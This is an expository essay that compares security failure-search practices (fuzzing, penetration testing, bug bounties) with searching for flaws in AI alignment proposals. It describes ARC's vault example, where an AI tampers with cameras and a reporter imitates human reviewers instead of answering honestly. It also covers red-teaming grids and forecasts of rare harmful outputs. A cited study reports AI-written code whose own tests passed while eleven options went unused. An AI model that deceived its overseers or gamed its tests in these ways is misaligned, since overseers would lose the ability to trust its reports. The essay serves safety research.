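# Fuzzing, penetration testing and bug bounties as models for AI failure search

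## What are the three practices, and what would an AI be asked to break?

Fuzzing, penetration testing and bug bounties are three established ways of searching for failures in computer systems. In fuzzing, a program generates many inputs and feeds them to software to see what breaks. In a penetration test, an organisation authorises specialists to attack its systems within agreed limits. In a bug bounty, a company offers a reward to any outsider who reports a genuine flaw.

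AI safety researchers write alignment proposals, which describe a method for making an AI system pursue what its developers intend and state the assumptions the method rests on. A breaker, who may be a person or an AI system, then looks for cases in which the method fails. Security is a natural place to look for a model because it has decades of practice in organising this kind of work. But security testers mostly work on software that runs, and running it settles most disputes about whether a flaw is real. An alignment proposal is often a written argument, which can't be tested this way.

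### The three practices

A fuzzer is a program that generates many inputs, runs a target on them and records the failures. An engineer first has to build a harness, which is the code or set-up that lets a tester run the target on chosen inputs. For an image library, the harness might be a short program that passes each generated file to the decoder. The engineer also needs a test oracle, which is a check for whether a result is a failure. (AI researchers also use "oracle" alone to mean an AI that answers questions.) The fuzzer produces a collection of inputs that made the target fail, and the engineer can replay each of them.

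The name "fuzzing" comes from Barton Miller, who set random testing as a project in his graduate operating-systems course in the autumn of 1988, according to his page at the University of Wisconsin. In December 1990, Miller, Fredriksen and So reported in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* that they could crash between 25% and 33% of the utility programs on any version of UNIX they tested. According to the textbook chapter *Classic Fuzz Command Line*, the testers piped random characters into 88 command-line programs on six versions of UNIX, or saved the characters to a file first so that they could repeat a failure.

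The test oracle was just as simple, counting a crash or a hang as a failure. *An Empirical Study of the Robustness of MacOS Applications Using Random Testing* (Miller, Cooksey and Moore) still used it some fifteen years later. This check works on any program and requires no knowledge of what the program is for, but it misses many errors, such as a calculator returning 5 for 2 + 2. It also misses some serious memory errors, because a program written in C may write past the end of its buffer and keep running. Engineers now compile in "sanitizers", extra checks that force a crash when such an error occurs. Many fuzzers also record how much of the target's code their inputs have reached, to measure coverage, the share of a defined set of items that a search has exercised.

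Penetration testing is done by people rather than by a fuzzer. The 2008 *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines it as testing in which assessors mimic real attacks to find ways round a system's security features. The testers and the client first agree on the rules and goals. The testers then map the network, compare what they find with databases of known vulnerabilities, and attack. A successful attack usually opens up more of the network, so they repeat the process from the new position, starting with mapping. In most tests, they look for combinations of weaknesses that give more access than any one of them would.

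A penetration tester shows that a flaw is real by exploiting it, whereas a vulnerability scanner only reports that one may exist. The tester then gives the client a report that describes the vulnerabilities, rates the risk and explains how to reduce it.

Penetration testing goes back to the time-sharing computers of the 1960s, which many people used at once over communication lines. At a conference in June 1965, security specialists asked for studies of how to break the protections on these machines. By the 1970s, the US government and its contractors were using "tiger teams" of attackers, who got into virtually every system they tried. A 1964 aerospace paper had already used the term for specialists who hunted for every possible source of failure in a spacecraft.

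In a bug bounty, a company publishes rules, lets any interested outsider search its product for flaws, and pays for valid reports, meaning those it accepts as real, in scope and previously unknown. Someone must triage the reports, which means sorting them into valid, invalid and duplicate, and ranking the valid ones.

In 1983 the company Hunter & Ready offered a Volkswagen Beetle to people who found bugs in its operating system. Netscape announced the best-known early bounty on 10 October 1995, for test versions of its Navigator 2.0 browser. A contributor to the cypherpunks mailing list, signing as Alice de 'nonymous, copied out the rules in *Bugs Bounty* (1995). The bug had to be new, and Netscape had to be able to reproduce it. Netscape also had the final say on which bugs were severe, as a company spokeswoman confirmed in Associated Press' *Bag A Bad Bug For Bucks*. It paid $1,000 for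 a severe security bug and gave an item from the company shop for a lesser one. People who found other severe bugs were entered in a draw for 50 mugs and 50 polo shirts.

The same mailing-list post also alleges a flaw in a browser feature that let a server hold a connection open and push new data to the user's machine at any time. The writer cited a Defense Department standard against unauthorised manipulation of a computer and sketched a message that might carry file-deleting commands, but offered no working attack. Netscape's rules offered payment for bugs that the company could reproduce, and this complaint was an argument about a design. Most objections to an alignment proposal are also arguments about a design, with no failure that others can reproduce.

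### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), illustrates such an objection with an imaginary case. ARC looks for alignment methods meant to work even in the worst case.

An AI operates the sensors and defences of a vault that holds a diamond. It relies on a predictor that takes the current camera view and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show later. The AI searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to human reviewers. Many of these sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One might stop a robber. Another might produce a video that looks the same by leaving a fake diamond on the pedestal or tampering with the camera.

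The obvious remedy is to ask the AI. If the predictor correctly forecasts what a doctored camera will show, its calculations must contain information about the doctoring. So the developers add a second output, the reporter, and train it to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" They reward it when its answer matches the reviewers', using only scenes simple enough for the reviewers to be confident.

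Two quite different reporters would do well in this training. Given a scene x (the video together with the actions), one outputs t(x), the answer that follows from the predictor's own representation of the scene. The other outputs h(x), the answer a reviewer would give after watching the scene. Christiano and colleagues call the first a direct translator and the second a human simulator.

- On the training scenes the reviewers are right, so t(x) = h(x). Both reporters get full marks, and the reward cannot separate them.
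- If the reviewers make a mistake on some training scene, the label is still h(x), and the human simulator scores higher.
- On a later scene in which the diamond has gone and the video hides the fact, t(x) is "no" and h(x) is "yes". The human simulator gives the wrong answer exactly when the answer matters.

Models are usually trained by gradient descent, which adjusts them step by step to reduce their error. Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious whether this would produce the human simulator or the alternative, and that this uncertainty is enough reason for worry.

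The failure can also leave no visible sign. Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the rules for a later contest for solutions, lists features of the world that a solution has to cope with. One is that after the tampering, no further action reveals that anything is wrong, because a convincing simulation has replaced the camera's view of the room. Miller's test oracle would have nothing to detect in that case. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a later restatement, reduces the whole task to distinguishing cases where the model predicts that the diamond will stay in the vault from cases where it predicts that the diamond will only appear to stay there.

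### Builder and breaker

ARC tests such proposals with a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy, and the breaker answers with a test case, a concrete scenario in which the strategy might fail. The builder says what the model ought to learn in that scenario, and the breaker describes something worse that the same training could produce. The builder can respond by asking for more detail, pointing out an inconsistency, or arguing that training would produce the intended model. If the builder wins that argument, the breaker has to find a new test case; otherwise, the builder has to find a new strategy.

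In the vault's first round, the builder proposes training the reporter on easy questions. The breaker supposes that the predictor and the reviewers each reason with a Bayes net, a diagram that uses arrows to show how variables depend on one another and can be used to calculate probabilities. The predictor's net might have a variable for what occupies each point in space, while a reviewer's net has just one for the diamond's location. The builder wants a reporter that translates from the first net to the second. The breaker points to the human simulator, which feeds the predicted video into the reviewer's net and reads off the reviewer's conclusion.

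Later rounds show both sides adapting.

- The builder has a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the reviewers, and label the scene with what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator uses number 9, while a reviewer happens to check only 12, 17 and 90, so a reporter that copies the reviewer gets the scene wrong. The breaker replies with a reporter that reasons as a very thorough human would and checks all hundred. It passes the training and still misses an attack that relies on some fact about transistors that no human knows.
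- The builder adds AI assistants that do science and extend what humans know. The breaker answers that gradient descent may acquire some knowledge more cheaply than science can. On a comparable computing budget, the predictor could then stay ahead of the people and their assistants.
- The builder has people adopt whichever Bayes net predicts the videos best. The breaker observes that the best net may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", which leaves people unable to use it to label anything.

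The Alignment Research Center singles out one of the breaker's moves in the contest rules because it applies so generally. The breaker assumes that you get what you train for, and imagines a model that pursues exactly the quantity the training rewards. Applying this move to reviewers' labels gives the human simulator.

To win a round, the breaker has to argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that it knows the answer is wrong. These conditions serve as a test oracle, but people have to apply them. In the published rounds, the same researchers write both parts and judge who has won. They say they rarely make a strategy or counterexample fully precise, but their rule is that it should always be possible to do so on demand, as a mathematician leaves a proof informal in the expectation that someone could formalise it.

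The standard for a test case is also low in one respect, since the case only has to be possible. Christiano and colleagues grant that no real model will reason with one tidy Bayes net, but they argue that messiness is unlikely to make honesty easier to train, so a strategy that fails in the tidy case should not be expected to work in a messy one. They also fear that a method that depends on people outwitting the AI could stop working soon after AI systems pass human ability, leaving little time to replace it. Those are decent reasons to care about the worst case, but they do not show that a possible failure is probable. A penetration test report shows an organisation that somebody got in, whereas a builder who loses a round learns that the argument for safety fails in a possible case, and may have no idea whether that case would ever arise in a real system.

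### Text, model or specification

A breaker could receive the vault proposal in three forms, and each form calls for a different kind of work.

The proposal is a few pages of text describing what data to collect, what to reward and why honest answers should follow, so attacking it resembles a design review. NIST separates testing, which exercises a system and compares actual with expected behaviour, from examination, which includes reading policies, architecture diagrams and other documents. Testing gives a more accurate picture of how secure a system is, but testers have limited time and avoid techniques that might do damage, and NIST considers them less likely than examiners to identify weaknesses in policy and configuration. Reading has a similar advantage with the vault, because anyone can see from the proposal, before any model exists, that the reward depends on agreement with reviewers.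 An AI breaker would return a counterexample in prose, which somebody has to judge.

The developers could also build a small version of the vault, train a reporter as the proposal prescribes, and give the breaker the trained model. This is dynamic testing, and all three security practices apply to it fairly directly. The developers stage scenes in which they remove the diamond and doctor the video. The harness feeds each scene to the model, and the test oracle compares the model's answer with the developers' record of where the diamond is. A wrong answer is solid evidence that this model fails, although the cause might be a coding mistake or too little data rather than the proposal. Right answers are harder to interpret, because the developers can't stage the kind of tampering the vault example is about, which no human would think of.

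The remaining form is a formal specification, which describes the system and the property it must have mathematically. The matching security practice is verification, which tries to prove that the property holds for every input, whereas a fuzzer tries only some inputs. One technique, symbolic execution, treats a program's inputs as unknowns and works out which conditions lead down each path through the code. If the forbidden outcomes are written in as checks, and symbolic execution covers every path without a check failing, it has shown that the program has no bug of that kind.

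For the vault, with r(x) as the reporter's answer, the property would be that for every scene x, if t(x) is "no", then r(x) is "no". The hard part is defining t(x), because a proof needs "the diamond is in the vault" expressed in terms of the variables inside the predictor. The Alignment Research Center wrote in its contest rules that it did not know how to do that translation. An AI could prove something about an easier stand-in, such as "the camera shows a diamond", and the proof could be valid even if a robber had already taken the diamond.

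## How does a fuzzer measure what it has searched?

Many fuzzers record coverage, which is the parts of the program's code that their inputs have run. The fuzzer uses this record to choose what to try next, and the engineer uses it to measure progress. The number of inputs tried is a poor measure of how much of the program the fuzzer has tested, because a million random files may all fail an image decoder's first check and never reach the code that decodes images.

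### The coverage-guided loop

American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), which Michał Zalewski released in November 2013, became the fuzzer that researchers compare others with. The engineer supplies a program and at least one small sample input, such as a valid image. A special compiler adds a few instructions at each branching point in the code, so that the program leaves a trace of its route as it runs. AFL puts the sample inputs in a queue and then repeats these steps:

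1. It takes the next input from the queue and trims it, provided the shorter version still follows the same route.
2. It mutates the input. The early mutations are systematic, such as flipping a few bits, adding a small number or overwriting a byte with zero. Later it makes between 2 and 128 random changes in a row, which may delete or duplicate whole blocks.
3. It runs the program on the mutated input.
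4. It records each jump from one block of code to another, and roughly how often the program made it. The counts fall into eight ranges: 1, 2, 3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31, 32–127, and 128 or more.
5. If the program made a jump that no earlier input had caused, or made a familiar jump a new number of times, AFL adds the input to the queue.
6. If the program crashed or hung, AFL saves the input for the engineer.

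The trace is slightly lossy. AFL keeps it in a 64-kilobyte table, where two different jumps can land in the same slot, and AFL may then overlook one of them.

The fifth step makes the search much faster than blind guessing. Suppose a decoder rejects any file that does not begin with four particular bytes, and compares them one at a time. A fuzzer that fills those positions at random gets all four right about once in 4.3 billion (256⁴) tries. When AFL gets just the first byte right, the program moves on to the second comparison. This is a new branch, so AFL stores that input and mutates it further. If every mutation changed the next byte to be matched, AFL would need about 256 tries per byte, or about a thousand in all. AFL also spends tries on other bytes, so the real number is higher, but still far below 4.3 billion.

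This advantage disappears if the program compares all four bytes at once, because a file with three correct bytes then takes the same branch as a file with none. AFL therefore lets engineers supply a dictionary of such values.

Böhme (2018) points out in *STADS* that errors are sparse among a program's possible inputs. Crashes alone therefore could not guide a search like this, and a fuzzer needs something more frequent to aim for.

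### What full coverage leaves out

Covering a line of code shows only that the line ran, and it may still fail on another input. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, Miller and Heymann, 2026) describes a case in tnftp, a file-transfer program. One of its commands takes two patterns, and the code looks for the space between them. If the user types a tab instead, the code finds no space, uses the missing result anyway, and crashes. Ordinary uses of the command run the same lines without crashing, so a tester could cover all of those lines and never see the failure.

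A program can also do the wrong thing without crashing. Shafique and colleagues had AI agents write new versions of ten Linux utilities, including less, which displays text a page at a time. The AI's version of less accepted and stored eleven command-line options but never used them. Even so, 1,217 of the 1,221 tests in the agents' own suite passed, partly because some tests checked only that the program accepted an option. A coverage tool would have reported that the tests covered the lines that read those options.

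Full coverage is often impossible because some code can never run under a given fuzzer. In *Reachable Coverage*, Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues use the title phrase to mean the number of code elements within the fuzzer's search space. Analysing which functions call which gives an upper bound on this number, but no method can decide in general whether a particular element is reachable. A fuzzer that has covered 60% of the branches may therefore have much more code to reach, or may already have reached everything it can.

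### Program behaviours as species

The engineer still has to decide when to stop. In *Assurance in Software Testing* (2018), Böhme describes a meeting with a company whose fuzzer helped certify medical devices. The certification scheme did not specify how much fuzzing was enough, and in practice each tester decided from experience.

Böhme's proposal, STADS (software testing and analysis as discovery of species), borrows statistics that ecologists use to estimate how many insect species their traps have missed. Each test input corresponds to one trapped insect, and the program behaviour it causes corresponds to the insect's species. A behaviour can be a path through the code, a crash at a certain place, or any other distinct property that a tool can detect. The rare species already caught give most of the information about unseen ones, so the estimates mainly use f1, the number of behaviours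 seen exactly once, and f2, the number seen exactly twice.

The first estimate is of the discovery probability U, the chance that the next test shows something not seen before in the search. Suppose behaviour i has probability pᵢ of appearing on any one input. The chance that it stays hidden for n inputs and then appears on the next is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. Adding this up over all behaviours gives the expected discovery probability:

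U = Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ

The tester doesn't know any of the pᵢ. But the expected number of behaviours seen exactly once is Σ n·pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, and dividing that by n gives the same sum as before, except that n − 1 has replaced n. For a large sample this hardly matters, so the tester can use

U ≈ f1/n

This is the Good-Turing estimate. Alan Turing developed the idea while breaking Enigma codes during the Second World War, according to his colleague I. J. Good.

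The second estimate, Chao1, is of the total number of behaviours S that the fuzzer could ever find. If S_obs is the number found so far, then

S ≈ S_obs + f1²/(2·f2)

When many behaviours have appeared once and few have appeared twice, the sample has covered few of the rare ones, so the formula adds a large number for those still unseen. The formula comes from an inequality, so under the model's assumptions its estimate is best read as a minimum. The estimate is close to exact if every behaviour is equally likely. If f2 is zero, Böhme replaces the added term with f1(f1 − 1)/2.

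Suppose a fuzzer has run n = 10,000 inputs and found 300 behaviours, of which 20 appeared once and 5 appeared twice.

- U = 20/10,000 = 0.002, so about one input in 500 should show something new.
- S = 300 + 20²/(2 × 5) = 340, so the fuzzer has found about 88% of what it can find.

These two results describe the same search. About 99.8% of further inputs will repeat a behaviour already seen, but 12% of the behaviours are still undiscovered. Those 40 behaviours have a combined probability of 0.002, so an average one appears once in 20,000 inputs.

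### A week of fuzzing an image library

Böhme ran AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library that many browsers use to read images. He compared the information AFL normally displays with the new estimates.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs run | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
| Time since the last new path | 17 min 44 s | 31 s |
| Paths seen once (f1) | 447 | 95 |
| Paths seen twice (f2) | 70 | 42 |
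| Discovery probability | 7 in a million | 8 in ten million |
| Estimated share of paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |
| Expected wait for a new path | 1 min 36 s | 15 min 9 s |

The estimates suggest continuing after 12 hours and stopping after 24. An engineer who looked only at the time since the last discovery might have done the opposite. That time depends on a single event, and in this run it often changed several times a minute, by up to four orders of magnitude.

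The fuzzer found no crash, so the discovery probability, U, was also an upper bound on the chance that the next input would cause one. This is because Böhme counted a crashing path as a separate behaviour from a path that did not crash, so any crashing path had to be among the behaviours AFL had not yet seen. Böhme uses this bound as a measure of residual risk, the chance that failures remain after a search has stopped. After 24 hours the bound was about 8 in ten million per input, and AFL was running about 1,400 inputs a second.

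The estimated total was less steady than it appears in the table. Chao1 gives about 6,370 paths from the 12-hour counts and about 5,200 from the 24-hour counts. By the end of the week, AFL had found 5,392 paths, more than the 24-hour estimate of the total, and the estimate had risen to 5,408. The figures were good enough to show that the search was slowing down, but an engineer would have been wrong to treat 97.9% as exact.

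### What the estimates assume

Both estimates assume that each behaviour keeps the same probability throughout the search. This holds for a fuzzer that always draws random inputs in the same way, but not for AFL. When AFL stores an interesting input, it starts mutating that input too, which makes nearby behaviours more likely. Böhme calls this adaptive bias.

The effect can be large, as in the libjpeg-turbo run. After ten minutes AFL had covered 70.5% of the program's statements, and a related formula forecast 71.7% at fifteen minutes. Coverage at that point was 83.3%, because AFL had reached a new region of the code. Eight of the eleven forecasts were within one percentage point, most of them made later in the run. Böhme argues that the bias shrinks as discoveries slow, because a fuzzer changes its behaviour less when it finds less that is new. In his experiments on six programs, totalling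 8.2 months of fuzzing, the estimates improved as the number of inputs grew. Later evaluations, however, found that estimates of reachable coverage tend to be too low.

Even if the probabilities stay fixed, the estimates apply only to inputs that this fuzzer can produce from its starting files and mutations. A flaw that needs a larger file than the fuzzer ever generates has probability zero in the model, so running the fuzzer for longer will not reveal it. The bound on residual risk also covers only failures that the test oracle can recognise. Böhme's example is an attack that gives a user privileges they should not have. The fuzzer might generate this attack but record it as an ordinary run.

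Some computer scientists have doubted that testing supports any estimate of this kind. John Rushby argued in 1992 that engineers can test a bridge at a few critical points because its behaviour is continuous, whereas software can behave differently on two nearly identical inputs. Hamlet and Taylor argued that a fuzzer which finds no vulnerability gives no confidence that none exists, however long it runs. Böhme replies that the ecological statistics don't assume continuity. He concedes that anyone can write a program with a branch that almost never runs, but says typical programs aren't like that.

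Böhme's reply holds for what his formula estimates, which is how likely a particular fuzzer is to run into a failure. Hamlet and Taylor were asking whether a failure exists. Suppose a program has a secret flaw that only one eight-byte value triggers. A random eight-byte input has a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance of triggering it, so a Good-Turing estimate near zero would be quite accurate about the next random input. But an attacker who has read the code could enter the value directly.

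In *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025) propose a more demanding test of the estimates of total reachable coverage. Nobody knows the true total for a large real program, so they plan to generate 100 artificial programs, averaging 100,000 lines each, from grammars that determine which parts are reachable. They will run the fuzzer AFL++ on each program for at least 24 hours, repeat this 100 times, and check how often the 90% confidence intervals of twelve estimators contain the true total.

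The second half of the plan uses 32 real programs. Many estimators group inputs into blocks of time, such as 15 minutes, and count which branches appear in each block. The block length is arbitrary, so switching from 15 minutes to 60 should not change the estimate much. If it does, the estimator is probably unreliable. This check can be done without knowing the true total.

The 2025 paper is a registered plan with no results, so it does not settle how reliable the estimators are. Liyanage and colleagues cite a discouraging precedent from 2024, in which Kuznetsov and colleagues applied the same kind of statistics to mutation analysis, where engineers make small deliberate changes to a program and check whether its tests detect them. The estimates shifted with the choice of sampling unit. The plan also mentions a more modest use of the counts that has looked reliable so far, which is deciding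 to stop once f2 has caught up with f1. By that rule, Böhme's search was not ready to stop after 24 hours, when 95 paths had been seen once and 42 twice.

### The exponential cost of new finds

The slowing in the libjpeg-turbo run is typical. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured it on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They ran LibFuzzer, a coverage-guided fuzzer from Google, for six hours on each of 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for testing open-source software, and repeated each run four times. They also ran it for six hours, twenty times, on each of 25 other programs with at least one known vulnerability. They ran another fuzzer, AFL, for 96 hours on each of five more programs and for 90 days on a sixth.

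They estimated the effect of using more machines by taking logs from single machines and dividing the times by 2, 4, 8 and so on, without running larger clusters. This assumes that the machines share every discovery instantly. A real cluster would lose some time to coordination, so their figures understate the time it would need.

Each doubling of the number of machines added roughly the same number of new finds, so finding each further vulnerability in the same time requires multiplying the number of machines again. A straight line fitted to new vulnerabilities against the number of doublings explained more than 97% of the variation, and the pattern for newly covered code was similar. Extra machines helped less on some programs. For example, AFL covered no more of the network analyser Wireshark in 45 minutes with the equivalent of 64 machines than with the equivalent of eight.

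Repeating known finds took comparatively little computing. LibFuzzer crashed 166 of the OSS-Fuzz programs in just under six hours on one machine. With 512 simulated machines, it crashed the same number in less than a minute.

A simple example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a program has one bug that appears once in 1,000 inputs, another once in 2,000, another once in 4,000, and so on. Finding the first bug takes about 1,000 inputs, which twice as many machines can run in half the time. But each time the tester doubles the total number of inputs, they find only about one more bug. Real programs need not follow this exact sequence, but their behaviours do seem to vary widely in rarity.

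Böhme and Falk apply this to a defender competing with an attacker. Suppose Google has stopped finding bugs with its usual 25,000 machines, uses 100 times as many for a month, and finds five critical bugs. Once Google has fixed them, an attacker running the same fuzzer for a month would need another hundredfold increase, to 250 million machines, to find about five more. This is reassuring for a defender who has already searched heavily, provided the attacker uses the same fuzzer. A different fuzzer, or even different starting files, would change which behaviours are rare.

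The curve isn't always smooth, either. On the XML library libxml2, AFL's coverage rose suddenly as the number of simulated machines grew, so Böhme and Falk examined runs that lasted three months. They found two separate phases, each following its own straight line. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, by Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, gives the example of stopping a search when it finds fewer than ten new branches every 15 minutes. If coverage is about to jump, a rule like that could end the search shortly before it reaches a new region of code.

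### Does more coverage mean more bugs?

Fuzzing researchers often compare tools by coverage because many runs find no bugs. Nearly half of the papers reviewed for *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) measured it. The review warned that maximising coverage has no fundamental connection to finding bugs, and that even if the two are related, a large increase in coverage may lead to only a negligible increase in bugs found. It also acknowledged that coverage-guided fuzzers generally do better than blind ones, which is the best argument for a connection.

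Direct measurements of the link between code coverage and bugs found have had mixed results. *UNIFUZZ* (2020), a platform for comparing fuzzers, measured rank correlations between lines covered and unique bugs found. Most were below 0.60, where 1 means two orderings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. In *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking* (2022), Böhme, Szekeres and Metzman ran ten fuzzers for 23 hours on 24 programs and found a very strong positive correlation between how much code a fuzzer covered and how many bugs it found.

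Yet the 2022 experiment also found no strong agreement between the fuzzers' rankings by coverage and by bugs found. The fuzzer with the best coverage could be the worst at finding bugs. Both results can hold because coverage and bug counts can correlate strongly across a wide range of results even when the order of a few closely matched fuzzers is uncertain. An engineer can reasonably treat a large rise in coverage as progress, but should be cautious about choosing one good fuzzer over another for its slightly higher coverage.

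Bug counts have problems too. On FuzzBench, Google's platform for comparing fuzzers, a ranking by coverage agreed with a ranking by bugs more closely than two independent bug-based rankings agreed with each other. This is probably because bugs are few and luck has a large effect on which fuzzer finds them. Benchmarks with deliberately planted bugs at least let researchers count the ones a fuzzer missed.

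### Blind and guided testing on the same programs

The September 2026 study of Linux utilities offers a more direct comparison. Shafique and colleagues, including Barton Miller, tested the standard human-written version and the AI-written version of each of the ten programs. For blind testing, they used an updated form of Miller's original tools, with 4,280 test cases and about 12 gigabytes of random data. For guided testing, they used AFL++, a volunteer-maintained successor to AFL, and several runs lasted days.

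Blind testing found 7 crashes and AFL++ found 10, with none in common. AFL++ also found 7 hangs, including all 4 that blind testing found. The crashes occurred in the following programs and versions; the rest had none.

| Program | Version | Crashes from blind testing | Crashes from AFL++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| dash | human-written | 1 | 1 |
| less | human-written | 3 | could not run |
| make | human-written | 0 | 1 |
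| ptx | human-written | 0 | 1 |
| ptx | AI-written | 0 | 1 |
| tac | human-written | 0 | 1 |
| tnftp | human-written | 2 | 5 |
| tnftp | AI-written | 1 | 0 |

Terminal access probably explains most of the lack of overlap. The blind tests fed interactive programs through a simulated terminal, which the AFL++ harness could not provide. Of the seven faults the blind tests found, three were in the pager `less`, which needs a terminal, and three were in a library that `tnftp` uses to handle interactive typing. The seventh was in `dash`, a command shell, where each method found one crash and missed the other's.

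The numbers are also small, and they include some underlying faults more than once. One fault in the typing library caused a crash in each version of tnftp, and the AFL++ crashes in ptx and tac all came from a shared library for matching text patterns. The study shows how much the harness matters, but not that blind testing is nearly as good as guided testing in general. AFL++ never ran the program less, so no estimate based on its runs, however long, would have included the three crashes found there.

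## What could coverage mean for an alignment proposal?

A compiler can list every branch in a program, so a fuzzer's coverage can be measured as the share of those branches it has run. A written alignment proposal has no branches, so anyone measuring how much of it a breaker has examined must first list what to count, and the measurement can't be more reliable than that list.

### Counting neurons

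Branch coverage reveals little about a neural network, because much the same code runs for every input and what the network has learned is stored in its numerical weights. *DeepXplore* (2017) therefore proposed counting neurons, the small units in the network that each output a number. As *RobOT* (2021) explains it, a neuron is covered once a test input pushes its output above a chosen threshold. If the tests cover 300 of 1,000 neurons, neuron coverage is 30%.

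The DeepXplore tool searched for inputs that raised this figure and also made similar networks disagree with each other. It exposed thousands of errors in 15 networks with a total of 132,057 neurons, including self-driving cars crashing into guard rails. But because it searched for both at once, these results did not show that coverage was a good guide to failures.

Later studies mostly found that coverage was a poor indicator of test quality. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found a weak negative correlation between neuron coverage and robustness. In one experiment, *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) took 200 test sets of 1,000 images each and compared each set's coverage with its share of adversarial inputs, which are images altered to make a network err. The rank correlation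 was −0.54, so sets with higher coverage tended to contain fewer altered images. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared several coverage measures with the number of faults that test sets revealed, and concluded that coverage was not a good indicator of that number.

A search for coverage may still reach some failures that other methods miss, even if the coverage percentage is a poor guide to how many are left. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, describe an earlier finding that searching for coverage uncovers fewer defects than following the network's gradients, which show how to change an input to increase the error. But they also found that retraining with gradient-based methods did not repair the defects that coverage-driven searches had uncovered.

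One reason for the weak link is that a neuron below the threshold can still affect the output, whereas a line of code that has never run cannot have caused a failure. Pushing a neuron over the threshold once also tests only one of its many levels of activity. *RACC* (2026) adds that neuron criteria do not scale to large language models and were designed for a different purpose. It proposes extracting safety-related concepts from a model's internal representations and counting them singly and in combination.

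### Counting kinds of request

Testers can also measure coverage by counting the kinds of request they have tried, without looking inside the model. *ASTRAL* (2025) arranges prompts in a grid by category of risk, writing style and persuasion technique. One cell, for example, combines financial crime, slang and an appeal to evidence. *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the ASTRAL tool works with 14 risk categories. A language model writes prompts spread evenly over the grid, the tool sends them to the model under test, and a language model judges whether each answer is safe.

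The even spread corrects a fault in older test sets, which had many prompts about sexually explicit content and few about political beliefs. The tool's developers hypothesized that it would also reveal a wider range of problems. A prompt template in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) still has slots for category, style and persuasion technique, along with newer ones for other features of the language.

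Spreading tests evenly can waste effort. In *FuzzingRL*, Xu, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested models that answer questions about pictures, using a grid of 24 abilities by 8 question styles. Most of the 192 cells produced few failures. They therefore trained the question-writing model to prefer questions that the target got wrong, and after four rounds the target's accuracy had fallen from 86.58% to 65.53%. This is a good way to find failures, but it no longer covers the grid evenly, and a fall in accuracy does not measure how many different weaknesses the questions exposed.

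A tester who ticks a cell after one safe answer has also learned very little about it, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. Innocent-looking changes to a request's wording could also change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

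### Forecasting what the sample missed

If testers can't try every input, they might estimate how bad the untried ones are. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the elicitation probability p of each query, the chance that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query can have a small but nonzero p without having produced a bad answer in testing, so a sample with no failures still contains information.

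They convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that among the highest scores

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

for some constants a and b. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the sample. To forecast the worst of n queries, they set S to 1/n and solve for the score:

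ψ ≈ −(log n + b)/a

As a made-up example, suppose the riskiest query in 100 has p = 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest in 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and on a straight line it shrinks by a third again with each further tenfold increase in queries. The forecast is therefore about 10⁻²·⁷ (1 in 460) for the riskiest query in 10,000, and 10⁻¹·⁸ (1 in 60) for the riskiest in 100,000. A developer who had seen no failures in 1,000 queries would have reason to expect failures in a large release.

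The forecasts were fairly accurate in the original experiments. When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of settings, 72% of forecasts for the worst query were that close, and the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. But they extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude and drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source.

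*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the method on prompts from real users that a dataset had marked as toxic. The unwanted behaviour was a reply that began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one case, selected for its large error, the forecast was about 60 times too low even though it extrapolated only eightfold, from 250 prompts to 2,050.

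Their explanation is that a small sample may contain no examples of a rare kind of input. Suppose one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a dangerous request. A test with a million prompts will probably include none of these, while ten billion prompts from users will include about a hundred. The highest scores in the test come from other kinds of prompt, so a line fitted to those scores may not predict the effect of the missing kind. Schwarzer and Niekum respond by retraining the model to make the forecast more accurate, which reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments.

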